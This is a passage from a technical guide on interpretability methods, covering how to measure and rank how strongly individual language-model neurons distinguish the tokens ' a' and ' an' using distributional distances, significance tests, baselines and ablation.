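where $m_{PQ}$ is the average gap between a random value on " a" and one on " an", and $m_{PP}$ and $m_{QQ}$ are the average gaps between two independent random values on the same token. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. For single numbers it equals $2\int (F-G)^2\,dx$, so it is close to Wasserstein-1 except that it squares the vertical gap. Squaring reduces the weight of small gaps that extend over a long range, which is exactly what neuron B has: its curves are never more than 0.20 apart. Energy distance gives A 1.94 and B 1.40, and so puts them in the opposite order from Wasserstein-1.

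Energy distance still grows in proportion to the activations, so doubling all of B's values would raise its score to 2.79, again higher than A's.

### Comparing densities

Total variation compares the densities point by point and takes half the area between them:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\int |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx = \sup_S |P(S) - Q(S)|.$$

In the second form, $S$ can be any set of activation values, however many pieces it has, whereas Kolmogorov-Smirnov allows only sets of the form "everything up to $x$". For neuron C, the difference is largest when $S$ is the interval from −1.73 to 1.73, which contains 92 percent of the values on " a" and 10 percent of those on " an". Total variation is therefore 0.81, about twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

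The overlap coefficient is the area that lies under both density curves:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min(f(x), g(x))\,dx = 1 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

A small overlap means the two distributions are well separated. The overlap is 0.32 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.19 for C. It is probably the easiest of these measures to explain, because it is visible when the two histograms are plotted together.

Total variation and Kolmogorov-Smirnov agree exactly for neurons A and B, as they do whenever the density curves cross only once. This may explain a result in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which selected language neurons with several measures and compared each selection with the one from the overlap coefficient. Kolmogorov-Smirnov's selection had an agreement score of 0.99, where 1 means identical sets, so few of the selected neurons can have looked like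 neuron C. The study used gate activations for this comparison, however, and more neurons might look like C when measured by gate-up products.

Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory. Its starting point is relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int f(x)\log_2\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,dx.$$

Relative entropy changes if one swaps the tokens, and it is infinite if $P$ has values where $Q$ has none. With histograms, a single empty bin can cause that. Jensen-Shannon avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

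$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1. If " a" and " an" are equally likely, it is the average number of bits the neuron's activation alone gives about which article occurred. This is 0.49 bits for A, 0.04 for B and 0.67 for C.

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the densities:

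$$H = \left[\frac{1}{2}\int\left(\sqrt{f(x)}-\sqrt{g(x)}\right)^2dx\right]^{1/2}.$$

Because it takes square roots, the Hellinger distance gives more weight than total variation to values that occur on only one of the tokens. For example, suppose one bin contains 1 percent of the " an" values and none of the " a" values, and another contains 51 percent of one token's values and 50 percent of the other's. Both bins add the same amount to total variation, but the first adds about 200 times as much to the Hellinger sum. A neuron whose activations are usually the same on both articles, but which occasionally takes a value seen only on " an", therefore gets a relatively high Hellinger score.

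Definitions of the Hellinger distance vary, so readers need to check which version a paper uses. Gibbs and Su leave out the factor of one half, so their distance has a maximum of $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1, and they note that other sources use the name for the squared distance. The version above satisfies $H^2 \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{2}\,H$, so neither measure can be near zero while the other is large.

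Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) used Hellinger distance earlier, in *TX-Ray*, to measure how a neuron's token preferences changed during training or on a new corpus. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 1,500 hidden units on Wikipedia text. For each input token, they recorded only the most active unit and its activation. They then averaged each unit's recorded activations by token and scaled the averages to add up to one, which gave the unit's feature preference distribution. One unit preferred the word "with" in both the first and 49th epochs of training, so the Hellinger distance between its distributions at those epochs was low.

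Each distribution in that work belongs to one unit and is over tokens, describing which words activate the unit most. An activation distribution belongs to one unit and one token, and is over activation values. Comparing " a" with " an" requires the variation in those values, which Rethmeier and colleagues averaged away. Their distance can show whether a unit's distribution over tokens has changed between two models or corpora, but not how well the unit separates two words. They also recorded only the most active unit, which leaves out a unit that responds strongly to " an" but always ranks second.

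### Size and spread

The measures give the three neurons these scores:

| Measure | A | B | C | Stays the same if one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | shifts or rescales the activations |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.50 | applies any increasing function |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.41 | applies any continuous increasing function |
| Total variation | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | applies any one-to-one function |
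| Jensen-Shannon (bits) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.67 | applies any one-to-one function |
| Hellinger | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.75 | applies any one-to-one function |
| Wasserstein-1 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.20 | shifts the activations |
| Energy distance | 1.94 | 1.40 | 1.34 | shifts the activations |

Dividing Wasserstein-1 by the within-token standard deviation reverses the ranking of the three neurons from B, C, A to A, C, B. Neuron A stays at 2.00, and neuron B drops from 5.00 to 0.50. Neuron C drops from 2.20 to 0.94 because its values on " an" have a standard deviation of 3.16.

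Dividing by C's large spread on " an" lowers the neuron's score, which is debatable because that spread is what separates the two tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation on " a" alone leaves C at 2.20, but then the score depends on which token is treated as the reference.

The raw distance also favors neurons like B in real models. When the language-neuron study ranked neurons by Wasserstein-1, those with the largest variance came first, and the resulting set scored only 0.47 for agreement with the set selected by the overlap coefficient. Energy distance scored 0.58, compared with 0.95 for Jensen-Shannon and 0.92 for squared Hellinger. Wasserstein-1 and energy distance also did worse when the study tested the selected neurons by changing their activations.

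The raw size of the gate-up product is partly arbitrary. Multiplying a gated neuron's up weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves the vector it adds to the residual stream unchanged, but makes its Wasserstein-1 distance 10 times larger. Multiplying the distance by the length of the output vector, $\|w_{\text{down},j}\|$, removes this problem. The result is the average distance the neuron's contribution to the residual stream has to move to turn one token's distribution into the other's.

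The rescaled Wasserstein-1 distance can be more useful than overlap, which is zero whenever the distributions don't touch, however far apart they are. For example, total variation is practically 1 whether a neuron's two distributions are $N(0,1)$ and $N(10,1)$ or $N(0,1)$ and $N(100,1)$. Overlap is better for finding neurons that distinguish the articles, but the rescaled Wasserstein-1 distance is the one to use for finding neurons whose output changes most between them.

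### What the nonlinearity changes

The last column of the table above matters because one can record a neuron before or after its nonlinearity. The relevant rule is the data-processing inequality, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* states for the whole family of f-divergences. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) puts it in words as the fact that discarding part of an observation cannot increase the divergence. The family includes total variation, Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger. If $T$ is any function of the activation, and $T(P)$ and $T(Q)$ are the distributions after applying it, then

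$$D(T(P), T(Q)) \le D(P, Q).$$

If $T$ is one-to-one, the rule also applies to its inverse. This gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two distances are equal.

GELU and SiLU are not one-to-one, because both dip below zero and come back up. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) reports that SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at an input of about −1.28. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, at an input near −0.75.

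Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is always very close to −0.75 on " a" and very close to −2 on " an", so the two pre-activation distributions don't overlap. After SiLU, both sets of values cluster around −0.24, and most of the separation is gone. Negative inputs are common in practice, making up about three quarters of the gate activations in Llama-3.1-8B.

So total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger cannot increase from the pre-activation to the gate activation. AUROC and Kolmogorov-Smirnov can, because they are only guaranteed to stay the same under increasing functions, and SiLU is increasing only above its minimum, at about −1.28. If one token's values lie on both sides of that point, SiLU can change their order relative to the other token's values. This kind of reordering can make the two distributions easier to tell apart. For neuron C, taking absolute values turned a pattern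 that AUROC missed into an ordinary shift.

Wasserstein-1 changes under almost any nonlinearity, including one-to-one ones. SiLU's slope is never more than about 1.1, according to Elfwing and colleagues, so no two values end up more than 1.1 times as far apart as before, and the distance can grow by at most that factor. It can shrink almost to nothing. Take two more neurons, with values that barely vary within a token:

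| | Pre-activation on " a" and " an" | Wasserstein-1 before SiLU | Wasserstein-1 after SiLU | Total variation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron D | −10 and −6 | 4 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Neuron E | 1 and 3 | 2 | 2.13 | 1 |

Before the nonlinearity, the Wasserstein-1 distance is larger for neuron D than for neuron E. After it, the distance for E is about 150 times the distance for D. Total variation is 1 for both neurons before and after the nonlinearity. This correctly shows that the tokens can be told apart by either neuron's activation, but it doesn't show that D's gate is practically closed on both tokens. D therefore adds almost nothing to the residual stream for either token, unless its up projection is very large.

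The inequality does not apply to the step from the gate to the gate-up product, because the product also depends on the up projection. The product can separate the articles better than the pre-activation does if the up projection differs between them, or worse if the up projection varies a lot for other reasons.

### Estimating the distances

In practice one has a finite number of activations, and most of these distances can be computed by sorting them. If both tokens have $n$ values, and $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th smallest on each, then

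$$W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}|.$$

For example, let the values be 1, 2 and 6 on " a" and 3, 5 and 7 on " an". The differences between the sorted values are 2, 3 and 1, and their mean, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is 2. Two of the three " a" values and none of the " an" values are at or below 2, which gives a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.67. The " an" value is larger in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

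The same approach fails for total variation. None of the three " a" values exactly equals an " an" value, so the raw samples have zero overlap, as would almost any two samples of continuous values, even from the same distribution. Total variation, Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger therefore need a density estimate, usually a histogram. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of each token's values in bin $k$, the overlap is $\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$.

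Binning causes two errors in opposite directions. The first is that it can underestimate the distance, because it puts different values in the same bin. By the data-processing inequality, the distance between the binned distributions can't exceed the true distance. The underestimate is usually small. For example, with 10 bins covering three pooled standard deviations on either side of the mean, neuron C's total variation falls from 0.81 to 0.78.

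Sampling noise raises the estimate, often by much more. Even if a neuron has the same distribution on both tokens, the two histograms will differ by chance, and every chance difference adds to total variation. The table gives the average estimate for a neuron with identical normal distributions on " a" and " an", where the true answer is zero:

| Number of bins | 250 occurrences of each token | 10,000 occurrences of each token |
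|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With 400 bins and 250 occurrences, a neuron that doesn't distinguish the articles would appear to have an overlap of only 0.46. That is close to the language-neuron study's cutoff, which accepted neurons with an overlap of up to about 0.40. The study found that the number of bins hardly mattered, but it had 100,000 tokens per language, enough to reduce the error to about 0.03 by the same calculation. When comparing two tokens, it's safer to merge bins before computing the distance, down to 50 or fewer if either token is rare.

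The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bins and is less noisy. With 250 occurrences of each token and no real difference, it averages a little under 0.08. Ramdas and colleagues explain that, in large samples, its chance variation is the same for every continuous distribution. One noise level therefore applies to every neuron with the same number of occurrences. For Wasserstein-1, the noise depends on the shape and scale of each neuron's distribution, so one has to estimate it separately for each neuron, for example by shuffling the token labels.

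A poorly chosen bin range can also distort the overlap. If the range comes from the neuron's values on ordinary text, a neuron that is unusually high on both articles may have nearly all of its values for them in the extra bin above the range. The overlap would then be close to 1 however well the neuron separates " a" from " an". Setting the range from the values on the two tokens avoids this. The two tokens should count equally, because otherwise the more common " a" largely determines the range.

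One can also estimate Wasserstein-1 from histograms by adding up the absolute differences between their cumulative shares and multiplying by the bin width. This treats each value as if it were at the middle of its bin, which shifts it by at most half a bin width in each distribution, so the error is at most one bin width if all values fall within the histogram's range. Values outside the range can cause larger errors, because Wasserstein-1 depends on how far outside they are and a histogram doesn't record that.

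Energy distance can be computed from the two cumulative curves, which requires only sorted values or a histogram. The pairwise formula takes much more computation because it compares every value with every other. With 10,000 occurrences of each token, it needs 100 million comparisons between the two tokens, plus those within each token, for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B.

The remaining computation is quick. The language-neuron study computed the overlap coefficient for all of that model's neurons, on every pair of its seven languages, in about 10 seconds on a CPU. Jensen-Shannon took 96 seconds. Comparing a single pair of tokens takes less work than comparing 21 pairs of languages, so it is easy to compute several distances for every neuron and examine the neurons on which the distances disagree.

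## Turning distances into a ranking

Sorting neurons by distance always puts some neuron at the top, whether or not any neuron in the model distinguishes the two tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and among that many, chance alone produces some large distances. Even if the top neuron's distance reflects a real difference in activations, the neuron may respond to the other token instead of the target, or to a whole class of words that includes one of the two.

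### How large a distance chance can produce

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the easiest to work with here, because its chance variation is the same for every neuron with continuous values. Suppose a neuron has the same distribution on " a" and " an", and one has $n$ independent occurrences of each. Except at small distances, the probability of measuring a distance of at least $D$ is about

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{n}}.$$

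With 100 occurrences of each token, the 5 percent threshold is about 0.19, which is reasonable for testing a single neuron chosen in advance. If all 458,752 neurons are tested, about 5 percent of them, or 23,000, would pass even if none distinguished the articles.

If the neurons varied independently, the largest of these chance distances would typically be about 0.37. A neuron with a real difference of almost one standard deviation between its means on the two tokens would have the same distance, so the two histograms would look like convincing evidence of selectivity.

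The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of neurons tested. The chance that at least one neuron passes by luck is then at most 5 percent, no matter how the neurons' values are related.

| Occurrences of each token | Threshold for one neuron | Threshold after Bonferroni | Typical largest chance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
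| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.038 |

Neuron B from the previous section has a true distance of 0.20. With 100 occurrences of " an", it would almost certainly miss the corrected threshold, but with 1,000 it would pass easily. At one " an" in 400 tokens, 1,000 occurrences require only 400,000 tokens of text, so collecting more data is usually the simplest remedy.

A very large sample has the opposite problem. With 10,000 occurrences, a neuron passes at a distance of 0.05, even though its two distributions may overlap by 95 percent. No two tokens occur in exactly the same contexts, so with enough ordinary text nearly every neuron would pass. It therefore makes sense to also require a minimum effect size. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in mice that respond to particular behaviours, and required both a p-value of at most 0.001 and at least 0.04 bits of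 information about the behaviour. Neuron B provides roughly that much information about the article.

### Permutation tests and false discoveries

For most other distances, the chance variation depends on the neuron, so one has to estimate it by shuffling. One pools the values for both tokens, assigns the labels " a" and " an" at random, recomputes the distance, and repeats this $K$ times. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real distance and $T^{(r)}$ the distance after shuffle $r$, the p-value is

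$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T^{(r)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{K+1}.$$

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this formula to compare representations across models, and notes that adding one keeps the p-value from being exactly zero. The smallest possible value is $1/(K+1)$, so passing a Bonferroni correction over all of Llama's neurons would take about 9.2 million shuffles.

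*Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which looks for patterns in language models' errors, uses a method that takes less computation. It applies each shuffle to all of its tests at once and records only the largest result. For neurons, one would shuffle the labels, recompute every neuron's distance, save the largest, and repeat this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5 percent of the saved distances exceed. Giving every neuron the same shuffle preserves the correlations between neurons, so a hundred near-copies of one neuron don't count as a hundred separate chances of a false positive.

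This method needs the raw values, which take up about 1.8 GB for 1,000 occurrences of each article. It also works poorly with the raw Wasserstein-1 distance, because the largest shuffled distance would nearly always come from the neuron with the widest spread, making the threshold much too high for the others. Dividing each distance by the within-token standard deviation first mostly solves this.

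Avoiding even one false positive is stricter than necessary if the list is only a set of candidates for further tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted neurons that are false. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{qk}{m},$$

and accepts the first $k$ neurons. Here $q$ is the share of false discoveries one will tolerate. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes this as much less conservative than Bonferroni and common in exploratory work.

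For example, suppose the procedure accepts 5,000 of Llama's neurons with $q = 0.05$. The p-value cutoff is then about 0.00054. With 100 occurrences of each token, this corresponds to a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.29 instead of 0.41. On average, at most about 250 of the accepted neurons would be false positives, most of them near the bottom of the list. This guarantee covers only the whole list. If someone picks out the twenty neurons with the most interesting activations, the share of false positives among them could be much higher.

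### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. It averaged the model's activations over each of 300 film-review sentences, then tested whether each layer's principal components correlated with the review's sentiment. Several correlations passed the uncorrected 5 percent threshold, though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

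A correction would probably remove those correlations. According to the paper, a harder case is an effect that is much larger than chance but no larger than in a network with random weights. Comparing current tokens is likely to produce many such effects. " a" and " an" have different embeddings even in an untrained model, so a neuron with random weights will usually have different values on them. This difference is real, so a comparison with shuffled data won't filter it out.

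To test whether training affects the distances, one can run the whole procedure on the same architecture with random weights and compare the results. Another check from the same paper is to rotate a layer's activations at random. If random directions separate the articles as well as the best neurons do, those neurons are not special, even if their distances are large.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used two such baselines in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", MLP neurons whose activations on the same text match those of a neuron in a separately trained model. In trained language models of about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew steadily with model size. The first baseline used untrained networks to test whether the architecture alone could explain the result, and found few matches and no such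 trend. The second misaligned the inputs to the two models, which resembles shuffling the token labels, and the trend disappeared.

### Occurrences from the same document

The thresholds above assume that the occurrences are independent, which they aren't if many come from the same document. A common approximation for the effective number of independent occurrences is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

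where $m$ is the number of occurrences per document and $\rho$ is the correlation between two of a neuron's values from the same document. The formula applies to means, so it is only a rough guide for other statistics.

Most writers use either " while" or " whilst" throughout a document. Suppose each word has 1,000 occurrences, 20 in each of 50 documents, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The effective sample is then about 208 per word, so the Bonferroni threshold should be about 0.28 instead of 0.13. If every neuron had this correlation, about 6 percent of those with no real difference, or some 28,000 neurons, would pass the lower threshold.

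A permutation test can allow for this by shuffling the labels of whole documents. Pospelov and colleagues had a similar problem because their mice's brain activity and behaviour both changed slowly. They shifted each recording in time relative to the behaviour, which kept the slow changes but broke the link between activity and behaviour. They estimated that 2 to 3 percent of the neuron-behaviour pairs they accepted were false.

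" a" and " an" usually appear in the same documents, so it is better to shuffle their labels within each document. Differences between documents then can't make the two articles look different. But neither method removes a real confounder, such as the difference in dialect between documents with " whilst" and documents with " while".

### Checking the winners on new text

Neurons at the top of the ranking are there partly by luck, so their measured distances tend to be too large. The usual correction is to split the documents in half, rank the neurons on one half, and measure the top ones again on the other. A neuron that reached a distance of 0.37 purely by chance on 100 occurrences of each token would average about 0.12 on another 100.

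Testing on the second half also allows a lower threshold. If only 50 neurons are tested on the second half, the Bonferroni correction is for 50 tests, and the threshold with 100 occurrences is 0.28 instead of 0.41. The two halves should come from different documents, since otherwise a neuron that responds to the topic of one long article could appear token-selective in both. The published distances should come from the second half.

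### From two tokens to one

The distance between " an" and " a" is the same in both directions, so a large distance doesn't show which token the neuron responds to. The neuron may activate strongly on " a" and stay near zero on everything else, including " an". It may also activate strongly on every word that begins with a vowel, including " an", which is then only one of thousands of tokens that activate it.

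For example, Dravid and colleagues took two neurons that were both active on JavaScript and used each to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several languages. The first, a Rosetta Neuron, had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect selection. The second scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 for a random selection, because it also responded to web code and related languages. They were classifying whole functions, not tokens, but comparing a pair of tokens can mislead in the same way.

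There are several ways to get from pairs to a single token. Write $D(A,B)$ for the distance between a neuron's distributions on tokens $A$ and $B$. One can take the smallest distance from $A$ to any comparison token,

$$s(A) = \min_{B \ne A} D(A,B),$$

which is large only if the neuron separates $A$ from each of the others. One can instead pool all the other tokens and compare $A$ with the pool. This is one-against-rest, the approach of the token detectors in Voita and colleagues and, for concepts, of *Psychological Concept Neurons*. A third possibility is to compute all the pairwise distances and group the tokens whose distributions are close together, as *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* did with languages. Finally, one can measure how evenly the neuron's activation is spread over the vocabulary, using entropy.

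These methods can rank neurons differently even with only four tokens. The neurons in the table below are invented, and each one's activations on every token are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The distances are Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances. The pool for one-against-rest is 50 percent " the", 30 percent " of" and 20 percent " a". The entropy treats the four tokens as equally common, and lower entropy means more concentrated.

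| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on " an" | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Mean on " a" | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean on " the" | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean on " of" | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Smallest distance from " an" | 0.38 | 0.68 | **0.87** |
| " an" against the rest | **0.80** | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Most separated group | " an" and " a" | **" an"** | " of" |
| Entropy | 0.68 | 1.37 | **0.56** |

Ranking by smallest distance and ranking by one-against-rest put the neurons in opposite orders. Neuron 1 responds to the indefinite article in general and barely separates " an" from " a", but it scores well against the rest because " a" is only a fifth of the pool. The problem would be worse in a pool of the whole vocabulary, where " a" would have an even smaller share.

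Neuron 3's smallest distance is larger than any other neuron's because its values on " an" are well above those on " a" and " the" and well below those on " of". It also has the lowest entropy, but that is because " of" accounts for three quarters of its activation. Ranking by the distance between " an" and " a" alone would also put neuron 3 first.

Neuron 2 is the only one selective for " an", and only the grouping identifies it. Its entropy is close to the maximum of 1.39 because its mean activation is at least 5 on every token. Subtracting 5 from all its values would reduce its entropy to zero without changing the distances.

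A simple rule that picks neuron 2 is to keep only neurons whose typical value is higher on " an" than on every comparison token, then rank them by their smallest distance. A second list can cover neurons whose typical value is lowest on " an". Testing whether " an" differs from every comparison token requires no correction for the number of comparison tokens, because chance would have to produce a large distance in all of the comparisons at once. It still requires a correction for the number of neurons.

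Requiring a neuron to separate its target from every alternative can shorten the list considerably. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 38 neurons in an image model as selective for a speckled texture. A neuron qualified if its response to images meant to activate it exceeded its response to near misses by a set margin. Only 18 of the 38 passed a stricter check, which required a higher average response to every type of activating image than to every type of near miss.

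The outcome also depends on which alternative tokens are compared. For " an", they should include " a", " the", " another" and the capitalised " An", as well as common words that begin with a vowel. A comparison with " dog" and " seven" would be much easier to pass. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) compares four parts of speech and applies a chi-squared test to how often each neuron appears among the important neurons for each part of speech. A significant result means the counts are uneven, but one still has to look at them to see which part of speech is responsible.

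*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) describes a case where the strongest association was not selective. Knauer and Rodner searched a model for tabular medical data for neurons that respond to a single type of diagnosis. Their association score depends on a neuron's rank among all the neurons, so for every diagnosis at least one neuron gets the maximum score, however weak the association. One of the neurons with the maximum score for transport accidents had a selectivity of just 0.30, meaning that transport accidents made up 30% of the neuron's total score across all diagnoses. Its p-value was 1.00 after a Bonferroni correction over all neuron-diagnosis pairs. They picked the best pair for each of four prediction tasks, and two of those four pairs were significant. They also note that selectivity tends to be higher when there are fewer concepts.

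### Token entropy

*TopK Language Models* uses entropy to find selective units without choosing a token first. Let $h(i)$ be a unit's activation at position $i$ of a corpus with $N$ tokens, and let $d_i$ be the token there. For each vocabulary entry $d$, the calculation is

$$\mu_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i=d} h(i), \qquad p_d = \frac{\mu_d}{\sum_{d'}\mu_{d'}}, \qquad H = -\sum_d p_d\log p_d.$$

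The entropy $H$ is zero if all of the activation falls on one token. Its maximum is about 10.4 for the study's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. $e^H$ is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if the activation were spread evenly over them.

The study trained ordinary and TopK models, each with 24 layers. In the TopK models, every layer except the last two keeps the 64 largest values of its hidden state at each position and sets the others to zero. In the ordinary models, the average entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the earliest layers, fell sharply around layers 5 to 7, and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the output. In the TopK models, it stayed between 6 and 7 until the last two layers, where it rose.

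An entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to an even spread over about 400 to 1,100 tokens, compared with about 12,000 for an entropy of 9.4. This is a large reduction, but the average unit is still far from responding to a single token. Part of the reduction follows from the design, because the models keep only 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 units in each layer at each position. The average unit is therefore zero at 94 or 97 percent of positions. These units are components of the hidden state, so the numbers don't carry over to MLP neurons.

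The paper describes $\mu_d$ as the average activation on token $d$, but the formula divides the sum by the size of the whole corpus instead of the number of times $d$ occurs, so common tokens count for more. Suppose an MLP neuron averages 8 on " an", 1 on " a" and zero on everything else, and " a" is eight times as common. The formula gives each article half of the total and an entropy of 0.69. Dividing by each token's own count gives " an" eight ninths of the total and an entropy of 0.35, which better describes how the neuron responds.

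The average activations also have to be non-negative, because otherwise some of the $p_d$ can be negative, and their logarithms are undefined. ReLU guarantees this, but GELU and SiLU don't, and a gate-up product is negative about half the time. Taking absolute values makes the formula usable but hides differences in sign. Entropy also ignores how much the values vary within a token, so a low entropy doesn't guarantee that the distributions are well separated.

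### Ranking within layers or across the model

One can rank neurons across the whole model or within each layer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, argue for ranking within each layer. They look for neurons that contribute consistently to a domain such as mathematics or coding. Their score measures how far a neuron's output points in the same direction as the total output of its block, averaged over many positions, minus a margin for uncertainty.

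In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, high scores were concentrated in the later layers for both coding and mathematics. A single ranking across all layers would have consisted mostly of late-layer neurons, largely because of their depth, so Wang and colleagues took a fixed number or percentage of neurons from every layer. Before averaging, the scores in a layer add up to the length of the block's output vector, so a layer with larger outputs has a higher total score, whatever its neurons do.

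The same argument applies to Wasserstein-1, with or without rescaling by the output weights, because activations and output vectors can differ in size between layers. It is weaker for Kolmogorov-Smirnov or overlap, which don't depend on size. A list based on those measures might still come mostly from early layers when comparing current tokens, because the residual stream there is closest to the embeddings. But that would reflect where the model separates the tokens, and a fixed budget would hide it.

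Taking a fixed number of neurons from every layer also selects neurons from layers that have none specific to the token. In the OPT model with 66 billion parameters, Voita and colleagues found that the token detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, while those in all the layers they searched together covered over 10,000. Each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not. The detectors for any particular token are therefore probably in just a few layers, so taking twenty neurons from each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would mostly add neurons that have little to do with that token.

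A sensible compromise is to rank neurons within each layer but apply the same minimum distance and significance threshold to every layer, leaving places in a layer's ranking empty if too few neurons qualify. The correction for multiple comparisons should count all the neurons in the model. Correcting for each layer's 14,336 neurons separately would lower the threshold with 100 occurrences from 0.41 to 0.36, but would allow an expected total of up to 1.6 false positives across the 32 layers.

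The uncertainty margin in Wang and colleagues' score is useful when a ranking includes both common and rare tokens. A distance of 0.30 from 10,000 occurrences is stronger evidence than one of 0.40 from 100, and subtracting a margin would rank it higher. But the margin has to reflect the number of independent observations. The formula treats the 98,560 token positions in their coding experiment as independent, although they came from 378 problems, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

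### What to report with a ranking

A list of neurons and distances is hard to judge without knowing how many neurons were in the running and what the distances would look like by chance. The following invented example has the necessary information:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and neurons tested | Llama-3.1-8B, all 458,752 MLP neurons |
| Tokens and position | " an" and " a", recorded at the article, without first positions |
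| Value recorded | gate-up product |
| Sample | 4,000 occurrences of each token from 1,500 documents, half of them held out |
| Distance | Kolmogorov-Smirnov, computed from raw values |
| Null and correction | 1,000 shuffles within documents, using the largest distance over all neurons |
| Rule for selectivity | highest on " an", and at least 0.5 from each of 40 listed tokens |
| Scope of the ranking | within layers, at most 20 neurons from each |
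| Result | 140 neurons selected, 121 confirmed on held-out text; 35 selected in a network with random weights |

The report has to give its rule for selectivity explicitly because there is no standard one. Dravid and colleagues say that monosemanticity, the property of responding to just one feature, similarly has no agreed operational definition. If someone dropped any candidates after inspecting them by hand, the report should also give the number dropped and the reason.

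It also helps to plot the distances of all neurons, with the shuffled distances on the same axes, and to show the results before and after correction. The well-known figure from the salmon study showed only the uncorrected result. According to *Go Figure* (2025), many readers misunderstood the study for that reason, even though its text explained the point repeatedly.

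## Testing the ranking by changing the neurons

A neuron can separate " a" from " an" perfectly even if nothing later in the model uses the difference. A ranking by distance shows only that a neuron's value depends on the token. Testing whether the output depends on the neuron requires changing its value while the model runs and checking how the predictions change.

Research on image classifiers suggests that a unit's selectivity is often a poor guide to its importance. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews an experiment that ablated units one at a time and found little relationship between a unit's selectivity for a class and how much accuracy fell when it was removed. Ablating a single unit is a weak test, since several neurons may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* avoided this problem by penalising selectivity during training. According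 to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks largely didn't need selective units, and lower selectivity sometimes improved their performance. The same review mentions an experiment that ablated several units together and found selectivity mildly beneficial. Most of this work concerns image classes, so it may not hold for tokens in a language model, but it is reason enough to treat the top-ranked neurons as candidates.

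### Choosing the replacement value

There are five common ways to replace a neuron's value on " an":

| Method | New value | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | may be far outside the neuron's usual range, or so close to its usual value that nothing changes |
| Mean ablation | the neuron's average over a reference set | also removes variation that has nothing to do with the article |
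| Resampling | its value on a randomly chosen input | brings in information about that other input |
| Counterfactual replacement | its value in the same sentence with " a" | requires matched sentences |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that harms the predictions least | requires an optimisation for every neuron or group |

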